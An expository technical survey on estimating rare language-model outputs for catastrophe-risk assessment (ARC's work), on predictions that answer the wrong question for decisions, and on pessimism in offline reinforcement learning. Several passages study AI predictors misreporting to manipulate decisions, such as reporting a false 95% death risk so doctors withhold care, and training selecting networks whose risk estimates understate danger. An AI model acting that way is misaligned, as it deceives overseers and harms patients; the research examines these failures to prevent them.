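Wu and Hilton tried to estimate the chance that a language model produces a given output when that chance is too small for ordinary sampling. They ran small models with one, two or four layers on eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or hexadecimal characters. For each kind, they picked up to 256 tokens (words or word fragments) that the model would output next with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured the true probabilities by running each model 4.3 billion times on each kind of input, then tested estimation methods limited to about 65,000 runs.

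One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution in which the rare output is more common, then corrects for the change. An input that is a thousand times as common in the new distribution counts for a thousandth as much. One version adjusts the probability of each input token separately. Another takes a random walk through complete inputs, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

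The other approach, activation extrapolation, can estimate the probability of a rare output without finding any input that produces it. It records the internal values from which the model computes its output, fits a distribution to them, and calculates how often that distribution would lead to the rare output. The simpler version fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The better version splits each record into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent, so it can pair every first part with every second part and turn 65,000 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

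Wu and Hilton measured the loss as p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q is the estimate. The table gives the averages over the eight kinds of input.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Activation extrapolation, normal distribution | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Activation extrapolation, two parts | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
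| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess represents ordinary sampling, which would almost never produce the output. Importance sampling did best, but its errors were still large. An estimate 11 times too high has a loss of about 1.5, and one 36 times too high has a loss of about 2.6. The comparison also makes every method look somewhat better than it would in practice, because Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates before scoring them, using a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other rare tokens. Someone limited to 65,000 runs would not know those probabilities.

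Activation extrapolation remained less accurate than importance sampling even with many more samples, so its main weakness was the assumption that the two parts are independent. Wu and Hilton still think activation extrapolation is worth developing, because importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the required output. If a model computed SHA-256, importance sampling would find no such input, while treating the output as random would give the right probability.

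Estimation would be harder in real uses. The inputs in these tests were independent random tokens, and each output was a single token, which a developer could simply block. A harmful plan or sabotaged code takes many tokens and can be written in many ways, so estimating its probability again involves a sum over a vast number of continuations.

### Estimates from a network's structure

Wu and Hilton did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which hopes to estimate how often an AI system would cause a catastrophe without waiting for one to occur in tests. In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) point out that sampling is extremely slow when catastrophes are rare, so even a perfect detector of catastrophic outputs would not be enough.

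Knowing a system's structure could make such estimates easier. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold at once, each with a chance of one in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then one in 10¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see a single case, but about 3 million runs are enough to estimate the three chances roughly and multiply them. Estimating each chance to within 10% would take about 300 million runs. But the answer depends heavily on independence. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true chance would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

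ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it comes from analysing how a system works, without assuming that untested cases resemble tested ones. For example, suppose the input to an artificial neuron has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the neuron outputs the input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A formula gives the neuron's average output, 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Sampling would take about 340,000 runs to get within 0.001 of that. A formula also gives the chance that the input exceeds 5, which is about one in 3.5 million.

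*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to whole networks. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple neural network in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and then applies a function like the one above to each result. If the layers are wide and the weights are random, each neuron's input is the sum of many small, nearly unrelated contributions, so it is close to normally distributed.

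The method keeps track of the remaining differences using cumulants, numbers that summarize a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order measure departures from a normal distribution, for which they are all zero. The calculation has four steps:

1. Write down the cumulants of the network's input, which here is normally distributed.
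2. At each multiplication by weights, calculate the new cumulants from the old ones.
3. At each neuron's function, approximate the function with a short series of polynomials, and use the series to estimate the new cumulants up to a chosen order K.
4. At the last layer, read off the first-order cumulant, which is the estimated average output.

The method estimates the expected value without running the network on any inputs. Wu and colleagues prove that, for the same average error, the best version of the method is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. The proof applies to networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, and only when the target error is small.

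In tests on networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the current code often takes longer to run than sampling because ARC has not optimized it.

The advantage was larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last layer to output 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output was the probability of exceeding 3. They used networks with four hidden layers and gave the method about as much computation as 5,695 samples require. Its typical error was below 30% for probabilities around one in 570,000, and sampling would need about 6 million runs to match that. The method beat all the alternatives they tested until probabilities fell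 to nearly one in 57 million.

Wu and colleagues hope developers can eventually train AI systems to reduce such estimates, so that the systems learn to avoid disasters that never appeared in their training data. As a first test, they trained a small network to imitate a random one using only these calculations. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. Training on estimated risk selects for low estimates, so it may favour networks whose risk the method understates. For this reason, Winer (2026) says in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that ARC's plan needs an estimator that stays accurate when systems are trained against it.

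### Deeper and trained networks

The method's guarantees cover only untrained networks, whose weights are random. Training gives the weights structure. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains that this can make specific higher-order cumulants, which the method ignores, much more important. ARC compares its result to the first step of a proof by induction. The missing step is a way to update the estimator each time training changes the network, using "advice" about which cumulants to track.

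Depth makes expected values harder to estimate even in untrained networks, because small errors accumulate from layer to layer. In June 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates on random networks. The first phase used networks 32 layers deep. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey of the published entries, reports that tracking third-order cumulants was 46 times better than sampling at depth 4 but only 1.3 times better, and unstable, at depth 32. Most of the best published entries used improved forms of sampling, some combined with calculations about individual neurons. The entrants at the top of the public rankings had not published their methods.

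The second phase of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, which closed in October 2026, used networks four times as wide and half as deep as those in the first phase (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*). Cumulants should work better on these networks, since Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows with the ratio of depth to width.

A problem can be manageable on random instances even if its worst cases are too hard. Hilton reports that ARC also has mechanistic methods that are competitive with sampling on several other random problems, including counting the solutions of random logical formulas. The hardness theorems do not rule this out, because they apply to methods that must work on every formula.

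ARC has made some progress on trained networks, but only in a very simple case. *ARC progress update* (2025) describes work on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the second set of weights is trained. ARC did not expect its cumulant method to work on these networks, because the largest cumulants may be high-order. Instead, the estimator would receive a summary of the network's structure, collected during training. ARC believed it could collect this summary but was still looking for an efficient way to calculate the answer from it. In June 2026, Winer wrote that ARC did not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem where the estimator must use such structure, and that continued failure on toy examples would be "a huge red flag."

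Studying the finished network may not be enough, for a reason similar to the one in the lock example. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no feasible analysis of its code would reveal more than running it does. Winer notes that if a network's weights were scrambled this thoroughly, analysing them would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to watch the whole training process and record each new piece of structure as it forms. The inputs are also hard to model, because no formula describes the messages people send to a chatbot. Winer suggests fitting a distribution to real examples, but says ARC has spent very little time on this.

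At present, the only way to learn how often a leading model solves a certain type of mathematics problem is to run it and count. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC that year, describes its programme as two bets. The first, which he considers very likely to be true, is that everything a trained network does has an explanation good enough to predict its behaviour. The second, to which he gives less than even odds, is that finding such explanations is not much harder than training the network. He puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%, and thinks that if the approach is going to fail, ARC may well find out within a year.

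## Predictions that answer a different question from the decision's

Even a predictor that makes no errors, and whose expected values are easy to compute, can lead to a bad action if it estimates a slightly different quantity from the one the decision depends on. It may predict what usually happened to people who took an action rather than what would happen to the next person who takes it. It may predict an outcome that changes in response to the forecast. Or its training may have given little weight to the errors that most harm the decision maker.

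### Seeing an action and taking it

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill and half are mildly ill. A drug lowers the death rate from 40% to 30% among severe cases and from 5% to 4% among mild ones. Doctors have given it to 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. If the hospital's records list treatments and deaths but not severity, a predictor trained on them will predict a death rate of 27.4% for treated patients and 8.5% for untreated ones.

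Both figures are exactly right, but a manager who compared them would withdraw the drug, which would raise the overall death rate from 18% to 22.5%. Giving the drug to everyone would lower it to 17%. Treated patients die more often because they were sicker to begin with. Severity is a confounder, a common cause of the action and the outcome.

Researchers distinguish conditioning on an action, which means looking at the cases where it occurred, from intervening, which means bringing it about regardless of its usual causes. In the standard notation, P(death | drug) is 27.4%, while P(death | do(drug)), the number the decision depends on, is 17%. More records of the same kind would not help, because the predictor already estimates the first number correctly. If the records included severity, the hospital could predict the death rate with the drug for each severity group and average over all its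 patients, which gives 17%. A trial that assigned the drug at random could also estimate this rate.

An ordinary forecast is enough for some decisions, such as whether to carry an umbrella, because carrying one does not affect the weather. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues have argued that many policy problems are of this kind and suit machine learning on past records. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues disagree in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages about algorithms that make decisions about people, and encountered no problem in which the best intervention could be found without a causal model. For example, a judge who knows that a defendant will probably miss a court date still doesn't know whether detention, a reminder or a lift to court would be the best response.

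### Self-delusion in sequence models

A model that predicts an expert's behaviour can act as an agent by doing whatever it predicts the expert would do next. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows how this can fail even if the predictions are perfect. In its simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert, without being told where the prize was, learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds a prize.

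If the model now has to choose a box itself, it picks one at random. It then predicts a prize with certainty, because the opened box always had one in the recordings, although the true chance is one half. The model has treated its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, which Ortega and colleagues call a self-delusion. To avoid this, it must treat its choice as an intervention, which leaves the probability it assigns to each box holding the prize unchanged.

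Doing so requires knowing what causes what. If opening a box made the prize appear there, the model's prediction of a prize would be correct. The recordings look the same whether or not opening a box has this effect, so they alone cannot show whether it does.

The error can also build up over time. Ortega and colleagues describe a slot machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and chooses it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose a model imitating this expert tries arm 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that arm 3 is the best, rather than any one other arm, to a third of what they were. But the expert would choose arm 3 six times as often if it were the best, so a model that treats its own choice as the expert's also multiplies the odds by six. The failed attempt therefore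 doubles the odds the model gives arm 3.

Ortega and colleagues published three sample runs of 20 rounds for each approach. The model ended up mostly choosing the best arm in all three runs when it treated its past choices as interventions, but in only one when it treated them as evidence. In the other two, it settled on a bad arm.

Language models can have this problem because each word they generate becomes part of the text from which they predict the next. If a model outputs a guess that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers, its later predictions may treat the guess as if it came from someone who had read the menu. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the rest of the text reveals what the original writers knew, and large when the text is ambiguous and the model cannot get more information.

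The proposed remedy is to let the model act during training while an expert who knows the hidden facts shows what they would have done at each point. The model's loss then depends on how well it predicted the expert's action, not on the action it took. Recordings are not enough, however many there are, because they do not show what the expert would have done after the model's mistakes. Conventional reinforcement learning avoids the delusion by treating an action as something the agent sets and learning only from the results.

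### Asking which action goes with a high return

Another way to get decisions from a predictor is to condition it on a good outcome and have it predict the next action. The Decision Transformer, introduced in 2021, learns from recorded attempts at a task, each labelled with its return, the total reward it earned. A developer then specifies a high return, and the model predicts the action that would go with it. Some AI safety proposals also condition a predictor to get useful outputs.

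This method can favor actions that did well by luck. Suppose action A always returns 1, while action B returns 10 one time in ten and −10 otherwise, so B returns −8 on average. Given a return of 10, an exact predictor assigns B probability 1, because A never returns 10. The prediction is correct, but choosing B because of it has an expected regret of 9. The predictor estimates the probability of each action given the return, but the decision depends on the average return given each action.

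Asking for a more modest return does not always help. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example with a safe action that always pays 1 and two gambles, all equally common in the data. One gamble sometimes pays 1 but averages −2.5. A third of the attempts that earned 1 used that gamble, so a policy that imitates those attempts averages −0.17, even with unlimited data.

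Paster and colleagues propose conditioning on average returns instead. Their method, ESPER, sorts recorded attempts into groups so that knowing an attempt's group does not help predict chance events. It then relabels each attempt with its group's average return. In the example with A and B, the labels would be 1 and −8, so nobody could ask for 10. The table compares ESPER with return conditioning and with CQL, a method that estimates the value of each action. The highest possible average score on each task is 1.

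| Task | Return conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, against an opponent who plays partly at random | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Paster and colleagues note that the usual benchmarks hid the problem because chance plays little part in them.

Return conditioning does work under certain conditions. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, consider tasks of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Suppose that at least a fraction α of the recorded attempts from each starting point earned the target return, and that each action has its usual result except with a probability of at most ε. Suppose also that the developer lowers the target by each reward as the agent receives it. With unlimited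 data, the policy's average return then falls short of the target by at most

ε(1/α + 2)H².

With ten steps and ε = 0.001, the shortfall is at most 1.2 if one in ten recorded attempts reached the target. If only one in a thousand did, the limit is about 100, which is uninformative because no attempt can earn more than 10. The policy is optimal when the task involves no chance after the start and the target is the best achievable return and appears in the data.

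But the best return may be extremely rare in the records. In one example without randomness, the share of attempts that would teach the policy the right first move shrinks by a factor of ten for every two steps of the task, to about one in ten billion for a 20-step task. Methods that estimate the value of individual steps avoid this problem because they can combine the good parts of different attempts. The 2026 paper *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* still lists these limitations as fundamental.

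A newer result makes the method look safer, though not more powerful. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) studies policies that imitate only the attempts that succeeded, as when developers train a language model on its own correct answers. Russo proves that exact imitation of successes never lowers the success rate. The relative improvement in any situation is at least the squared coefficient of variation of the actions' success rates (their standard deviation divided by their average, all squared). If the old policy chose at random between two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, the new policy raises the success rate only from 50% to 50.005%, while always choosing the better action would raise it to 50.5%.

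Russo's theorem and the earlier counterexamples are compatible. In one of Brandfonbrener's counterexamples, a good action succeeds 99% of the time and a bad one 1%, but the old policy chose the good one only 1% of the time. The two actions are therefore equally common among the successes, so the new policy chooses each half the time and succeeds 50% of the time. This improves on the old policy's 2% success rate but still leaves a regret of 0.49.

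The theorem's guarantee does not cover asking for a return of 10 in the example with A and B, because earning 10 is a different goal from a high average. If the records contain A and B equally often, their average return is −3.5, and imitating the attempts that earned 10 lowers it to −8. Russo's alternative, which is faithful to the goal of a high average, rescales returns to lie between 0 and 1 and labels each attempt a success with a probability equal to its rescaled return. A then succeeds 55% of the time and B 10%. Imitating the successes means choosing A 85% of the time, which raises the average return to −0.4, and a second round raises it to 0.7.

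A moderate threshold for success can speed up improvement. Russo simulated a choice among 99 erratic options worth 0.5 on average and one steady option worth 0.9. Counting only fairly high returns as successes favoured the steady option and beat the faithful method. Counting only the very highest returns favoured the erratic options and did worse than the original policy.

For language models, Russo also derives a direct link between prediction and performance. Generating text involves no external randomness, since each new word is added to the end. If a model's excess log loss on successful answers is d nats per answer, its success rate differs from that of exact imitation by at most √(d/2). An excess of 0.0002 nats therefore lowers the success rate by at most one percentage point. Near-optimal prediction is enough here to match the policy that imitates successes, but that policy may be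 far from the best one.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Researchers call a prediction performative if making it affects what it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a bank that charges applicants more interest if its model predicts that they are likely to default, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose a group of applicants each have a 10% chance of defaulting at a low interest rate and a 25% chance at a high one, and the bank charges the high rate when its forecast exceeds 15%. Whether the bank forecasts 10% or 25%, the repayment records would match the forecast, so checking its accuracy would not reveal that the higher forecast did harm.

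*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this as a distribution shift caused by deploying the model. Retraining on the new data may therefore cause another shift.

In other cases no forecast is correct. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. The table shows how a single forecast for these patients would score.

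| Forecast | Extra care? | Actual death rate | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 90% | 1.47 |
| 70% | No | 90% | 0.44 |
| 71% | Yes | 20% | 1.06 |
| 90% | Yes | 20% | 1.86 |

The best-scoring forecast is 70%, the highest that does not trigger extra care. Without that care, 90 of every 100 such patients die instead of 20.

Ordinary training would not settle on the 70% forecast. When the model forecasts 90%, doctors give extra care and deaths fall to 20%. Retraining then lowers the forecast, doctors withhold the extra care, and deaths rise again. A predictor would arrive at 70% only if some process selected forecasts by how well they score after influencing the outcome. Hudson suggests this could happen if, for example, the model itself searched for the forecast with the best expected score, or developers kept the models with the best record in use.

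The unit's decision depends on two numbers, the risk with extra care and the risk without it, so one remedy is to ask for both. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that this restores a correct answer if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action people take, because the probability of the outcome given the action then does not depend on the forecast. In the hospital, forecasts of 90% without extra care and 20% with it are correct whatever the doctors do.

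However, a predictor trained for the best score may not report those numbers, because the hospital can check only the forecast for the action it takes. If the predictor reports the correct risks of death, 90% without extra care and 20% with it, the doctors give the care and the expected log loss is 0.50. If it reports 90% without care and 95% with it, the doctors withhold care and nobody discovers that the 95% is false. The expected loss is then only 0.33, because a 90% chance of death is easier to predict than a 20% one. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can make honest reporting the best strategy for a single predictor.

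Hudson's remedy is to use two or more predictors and score each by its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. The decision maker takes the action with the most favourable forecast from any of them. If both predictors in the hospital report the false 95%, each scores zero. If one switches to the correct 20%, the doctors give extra care, and that predictor's log loss is 0.50 while the other's is 2.41, so their scores are 1.91 and −1.91. Neither predictor benefits from steering the doctors towards a more predictable outcome, since that would improve both predictors' accuracy equally and leave their scores unchanged.

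A predictor that made a bad action look good would also lose. If it claimed that only 5% of patients die without extra care, the doctors would withhold that care, and a rival that had reported 90% would score much better. Hudson proves that the decision maker takes the best action in every equilibrium, meaning every set of reports in which no predictor could gain by changing only its own report. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones guarantee this whatever the decision maker's preferences.

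The proof assumes that every predictor has access to the true probabilities. Hudson tested the method with imperfect models in a small simulated environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained in the usual way, with training that accounted for how forecasts influenced the choice, became more accurate about the chosen actions but less accurate overall, and the decision maker's utility stopped rising early. Under zero-sum scoring, overall accuracy and utility kept improving, and the method also removed manipulation that a model had already learned. These tests are encouraging, but nobody has shown that the method works for powerful models or on real data.

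The options also have to be specific enough. Hudson's example is a diner who asks for forecasts about restaurants but not about dishes, so a forecast that the food will disappoint could still influence what the diner orders. Describing actions in more detail makes the list of options much longer, though repeatedly splitting it in half finds the best of a million options in about 20 comparisons. Forecasts for actions not taken can still be wrong, which matters if someone uses them for another purpose, such as training a model.

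Another remedy is for the decision maker to sometimes choose at random, giving every action some chance. The decision maker can then reward honest forecasts about all the actions, but must occasionally take terrible ones. Boeken and colleagues also consider rewarding the predictor according to how well things turn out for the decision maker, with a small bonus for accuracy. This makes the predictor's interests match the decision maker's, but someone has to write down the utility function.

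### When training weighs errors differently from the decision

In the umbrella example, where the true chance of rain was 30%, a forecast of 90% had a much larger excess log loss than a forecast of 10%, but only the 10% forecast led to a bad choice. Decision-focused training tries to fix such mismatches by replacing the usual loss with the regret of the decision that the prediction leads to. The 90% forecast would then score 0 and the 10% forecast would score 0.14. Like the work on objective mismatch in control, this approach aims to use a model's limited capacity to reduce the errors that affect decisions.

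Training a predictor directly on how good the resulting decisions are is difficult, however, because a decision changes only when the forecast crosses the switching point, 12.5% in this example. Small adjustments to the forecast therefore usually have no effect, which leaves the training algorithm without a direction for improvement. Developers instead use substitute measures that change more gradually with the forecast. A predictor trained for one decision may also be useless for others. A 90% forecast of rain is good enough for someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, but could mislead a farmer deciding whether to water a field.

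A company that sells predictions may not know what decisions its customers face. It can still offer them calibration, which means, for example, that it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast of rain. Calibration is hard to check when there are many possible outcomes. If a skin-disease model assigns probabilities to ten diagnoses and rounds each to the nearest tenth, it can give 92,378 different forecasts, and checking calibration requires a separate group of patients for each one.

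Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, propose checking only what affects decisions. Take a set of loss functions, one for each possible decision maker, and the decision rules that are best for at least one of them. A predictor is decision calibrated for that set if, for every loss function L and every rule D with the same available actions,

average of L(predicted outcome, D) = average of L(actual outcome, D),

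where the predicted outcome is a random draw from the predicted probabilities. A decision maker can calculate the left side in advance and pays the right side.

A decision maker who takes the action with the lowest predicted loss has zero disappointment on average, because the equation holds for the rule they use. They also could not do better by following another decision maker's rule, because their own rule has the lowest predicted loss and the actual loss equals the predicted loss for both rules. The same predictions can therefore serve every decision maker in the set.

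Zhao and colleagues show that if each decision maker has a limited number of actions, the data needed for decision calibration grows only polynomially with the number of actions and possible outcomes, while full calibration can need exponentially more. Their algorithm, which adjusts a predictor after training, improved decisions in tests on images of skin lesions and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Finding the errors can still take too much computation, and *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even with only two actions.

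The guarantee is also limited in three ways. It compares a rule only with other ways of using the same predictions, so it can hold even when those predictions are uninformative. If it rains on a quarter of days, a forecast of 25% every day is perfectly calibrated, but someone who relies on it always takes an umbrella and loses 0.15 a day on average, twice as much as someone who knows each day's weather. The equation holds on average over a whole population, so predictions can still be too high for some patients and too low for others. The guarantee also requires that the action not affect the outcome being predicted, so it does not help with confounding or performative forecasts.

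### An experiment in which costs in the training loss backfired

Developers often make training reflect a decision's consequences by giving more weight to the errors that matter most. If missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, they can multiply the loss on pneumonia cases by 99. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) compared this with training on ordinary log loss and adjusting the predictions afterwards. The adjustment multiplies each predicted probability by its weight and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a 5% chance of pneumonia becomes 84%. Choosing the diagnosis with the highest adjusted figure then accounts for how serious each error is.

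The comparison covered two applications. Neural networks diagnosed diseases from chest X-rays, with extra weight on one of four conditions at a time. Transformers classified everyday images from two standard collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with extra weight on the hardest class in each. The emphasized class always had 99 times the weight of any other. Autor and colleagues trained each model five times with each method and measured the weighted loss and the value of the final classifications on new images. The table shows the average of the best results from each run.

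| Emphasized class | Weighted loss, costs in training | Weighted loss, costs applied afterwards | Classification value, costs in training | Classification value, costs applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Lung infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
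| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Training on the weighted loss resulted in a higher weighted loss in every case than applying the costs afterwards. Except for lung infiltration, the worst of the five runs with costs applied afterwards had a lower weighted loss than the best run with costs in training. The differences in the final classifications were smaller, and for two conditions there were none, because a better probability often leads to the same diagnosis.

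Autor and colleagues explain this by separating what a model learns from how it uses that knowledge. With the 99-to-1 weights, the best output for a patient with a 20% chance of pneumonia is 96%, and for one with a 60% chance it is 99%. The weights correctly push the model towards diagnosing pneumonia in both cases, but learning to tell the two patients apart reduces the loss only slightly. Training follows reductions in loss, so it makes less progress when they are this small.

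This explanation implies that the weights need not always do harm. They increase the reward for learning at extreme probabilities, so Autor and colleagues think they could help where the early stages of learning are very easy. The experiments tested only one way of putting costs into training, with very unequal weights and only on classification, so they do not show that decision-focused training fails in general. Training with the weights still gave better results on the weighted measures than ignoring the costs altogether, with no weights in training and no adjustment to the predictions afterward.

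## Caution, limited search and their guarantees

A decision maker relying on an imperfect model can lower the model's doubtful estimates, search less thoroughly, or test the actions the search ranks highest and correct the model. These methods can provably limit the damage from the model's errors, but only if the decision maker knows something beyond the model's estimates, such as how large the errors can be or which behaviour is already safe.

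### Choosing by a lower bound

Pessimism means choosing by a cautious lower estimate of value in place of the best estimate. Suppose that, for every action a, the true value V(a) is at least L(a), and that the decision maker takes the action with the highest L. Then

V(best) − V(chosen) ≤ V(best) − L(chosen)

≤ V(best) − L(best).

The first line holds because the chosen action's true value is at least its lower bound. The second line holds because no action has a larger lower bound than the chosen one. Regret is therefore at most the difference between the best action's true value and that action's lower bound.

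Ordinary maximization has regret of at most 2e, where e is the largest error on any action. Pessimism chooses the action with the highest lower bound L(a), and its regret is at most the gap between the best action's true value and its lower bound. The lower bounds for other actions can therefore be very loose, as long as they are valid. If L(a) is the estimate M(a) minus a penalty u(a) at least as large as the error in M(a), regret is at most 2u(best). Bayesian shrinkage also lowers uncertain estimates, but it needs a prior, while pessimism needs only a limit on the error.

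Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, point out that choosing the action with the highest estimate may favor an action only because the data contain few trials of it. Suppose one action has a true value of 0.5 and 10,000 recorded trials, while 1,000 others have a true value of 0 and one trial each. Each trial's result has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 1,000 single results averages 3.2, so maximization almost always picks a worthless action. Subtracting four standard errors from each estimate lowers the well-tested action's estimate by 0.04 and each of the others by 4. The resulting lower bounds are all at or below the true values about 97% of the time, and choosing the action with the highest lower bound selects the well-tested one more than 99% of the time.

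But a pessimistic agent also passes over good actions that have little data. If one of the thousand were really worth 2, the pessimistic agent would miss it about 99 times in 100. An agent that can collect new data often overestimates uncertain actions instead, so that it tries them and learns their value. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this optimism backfires when the data are fixed, because the agent never gets the feedback that would correct its overestimates.

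Jin and colleagues extend the guarantee to sequences of actions. If the penalty is at least as large as the error in every state and action, regret is at most twice the total penalty along the path the best policy would take. The data therefore need not cover other paths well. For a class of problems with a simple linear structure, they also prove that no method could have a much better worst case with the same data.

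### Uncertainty penalties in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings, with no new trials, so no real outcome will correct a policy that exploits a dynamics model's errors. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the reward r for action a in state s with

r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u measures the model's uncertainty about the next state and λ sets the size of the penalty. They prove that if u never understates the model's error and λ is large enough, a policy's penalized total in the model never exceeds its true total. The trained policy's regret is then at most 2λ times the total uncertainty along the best policy's path in the model. With rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, λ is 99. If u is 0.001 at every step of that path, the regret is at most about 20 out of a possible 100.

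In practice, nobody has a u that is certain to cover the error. Yu and colleagues train an ensemble of neural networks, each of which learns separately to predict a normal distribution for the next state. They set u to the largest standard deviation that any network predicts. They acknowledge that this "lacks theoretical guarantees" and leave λ for the user to choose.

A predicted standard deviation partly reflects real randomness. If an action's outcome depends on a fair coin, every network may correctly predict a wide spread, and the penalty applies even though the model has nothing left to learn. Disagreement between the networks is a better sign of missing data. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses this disagreement to train policies for real robots.

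MOReL, another method from 2020, ends a simulated run as soon as the uncertainty passes a threshold, instead of applying a gradual penalty. This discourages the policy from leaving familiar states. Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty lets a policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar ground. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does both, applying a penalty inside the familiar region and ending the run at its edge.

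Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on 12 sets of recordings from simulated walking and running robots. Random behaviour scores about 0 on these tests and an expert about 100. MOPO averaged 37, compared with 24 for the algorithm it builds on, which has no penalty, and 25 for imitating the recordings. MOPO did worse than both on one dataset, which mixed expert runs with weaker ones, scoring 24 compared with 112 for imitation.

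The penalty still allowed policies to go beyond the recorded behavior. In one test, the recordings showed a simulated cheetah running, but the new task rewarded jumping. MOPO's policy scored 4,017 on the new task, more than twice what the best recorded run would have scored.

A gradual penalty may still be too weak where failures are dangerous. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) tested one on control from camera images and describes such penalties as "insufficient for safety". Without the penalty, overestimated values left the policy unable to do anything meaningful. Adding it made the policy work, but performance was still poor in the hardest setting.

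### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

The uncertainty estimate u(a) is itself a prediction, and a search for the highest penalized estimate, M(a) − u(a), favours actions where the model overestimates by more than u(a). Suppose u(a) is at least as large as the error for 99.99% of a million actions. That leaves 100 actions where it is too small, and the search will wrongly pick one of them if its penalized estimate is high enough. A larger penalty would leave fewer such actions but also rule out more good ones.

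Disagreement among an ensemble's models shows where data are scarce, but it does not detect errors that all the models share. In the earlier dose example, straight lines fitted to separate large datasets would all overestimate the benefit of the highest dose by the same amount, so their disagreement, and the penalty, would be zero. Models trained on the hospital records that omitted severity would likewise all predict that treated patients die more often.

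*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) notes that inaccurate uncertainty estimates often lead to worse policies. It treats the whole dynamics model as uncertain and considers how that uncertainty affects long-run reward, instead of penalizing individual steps.

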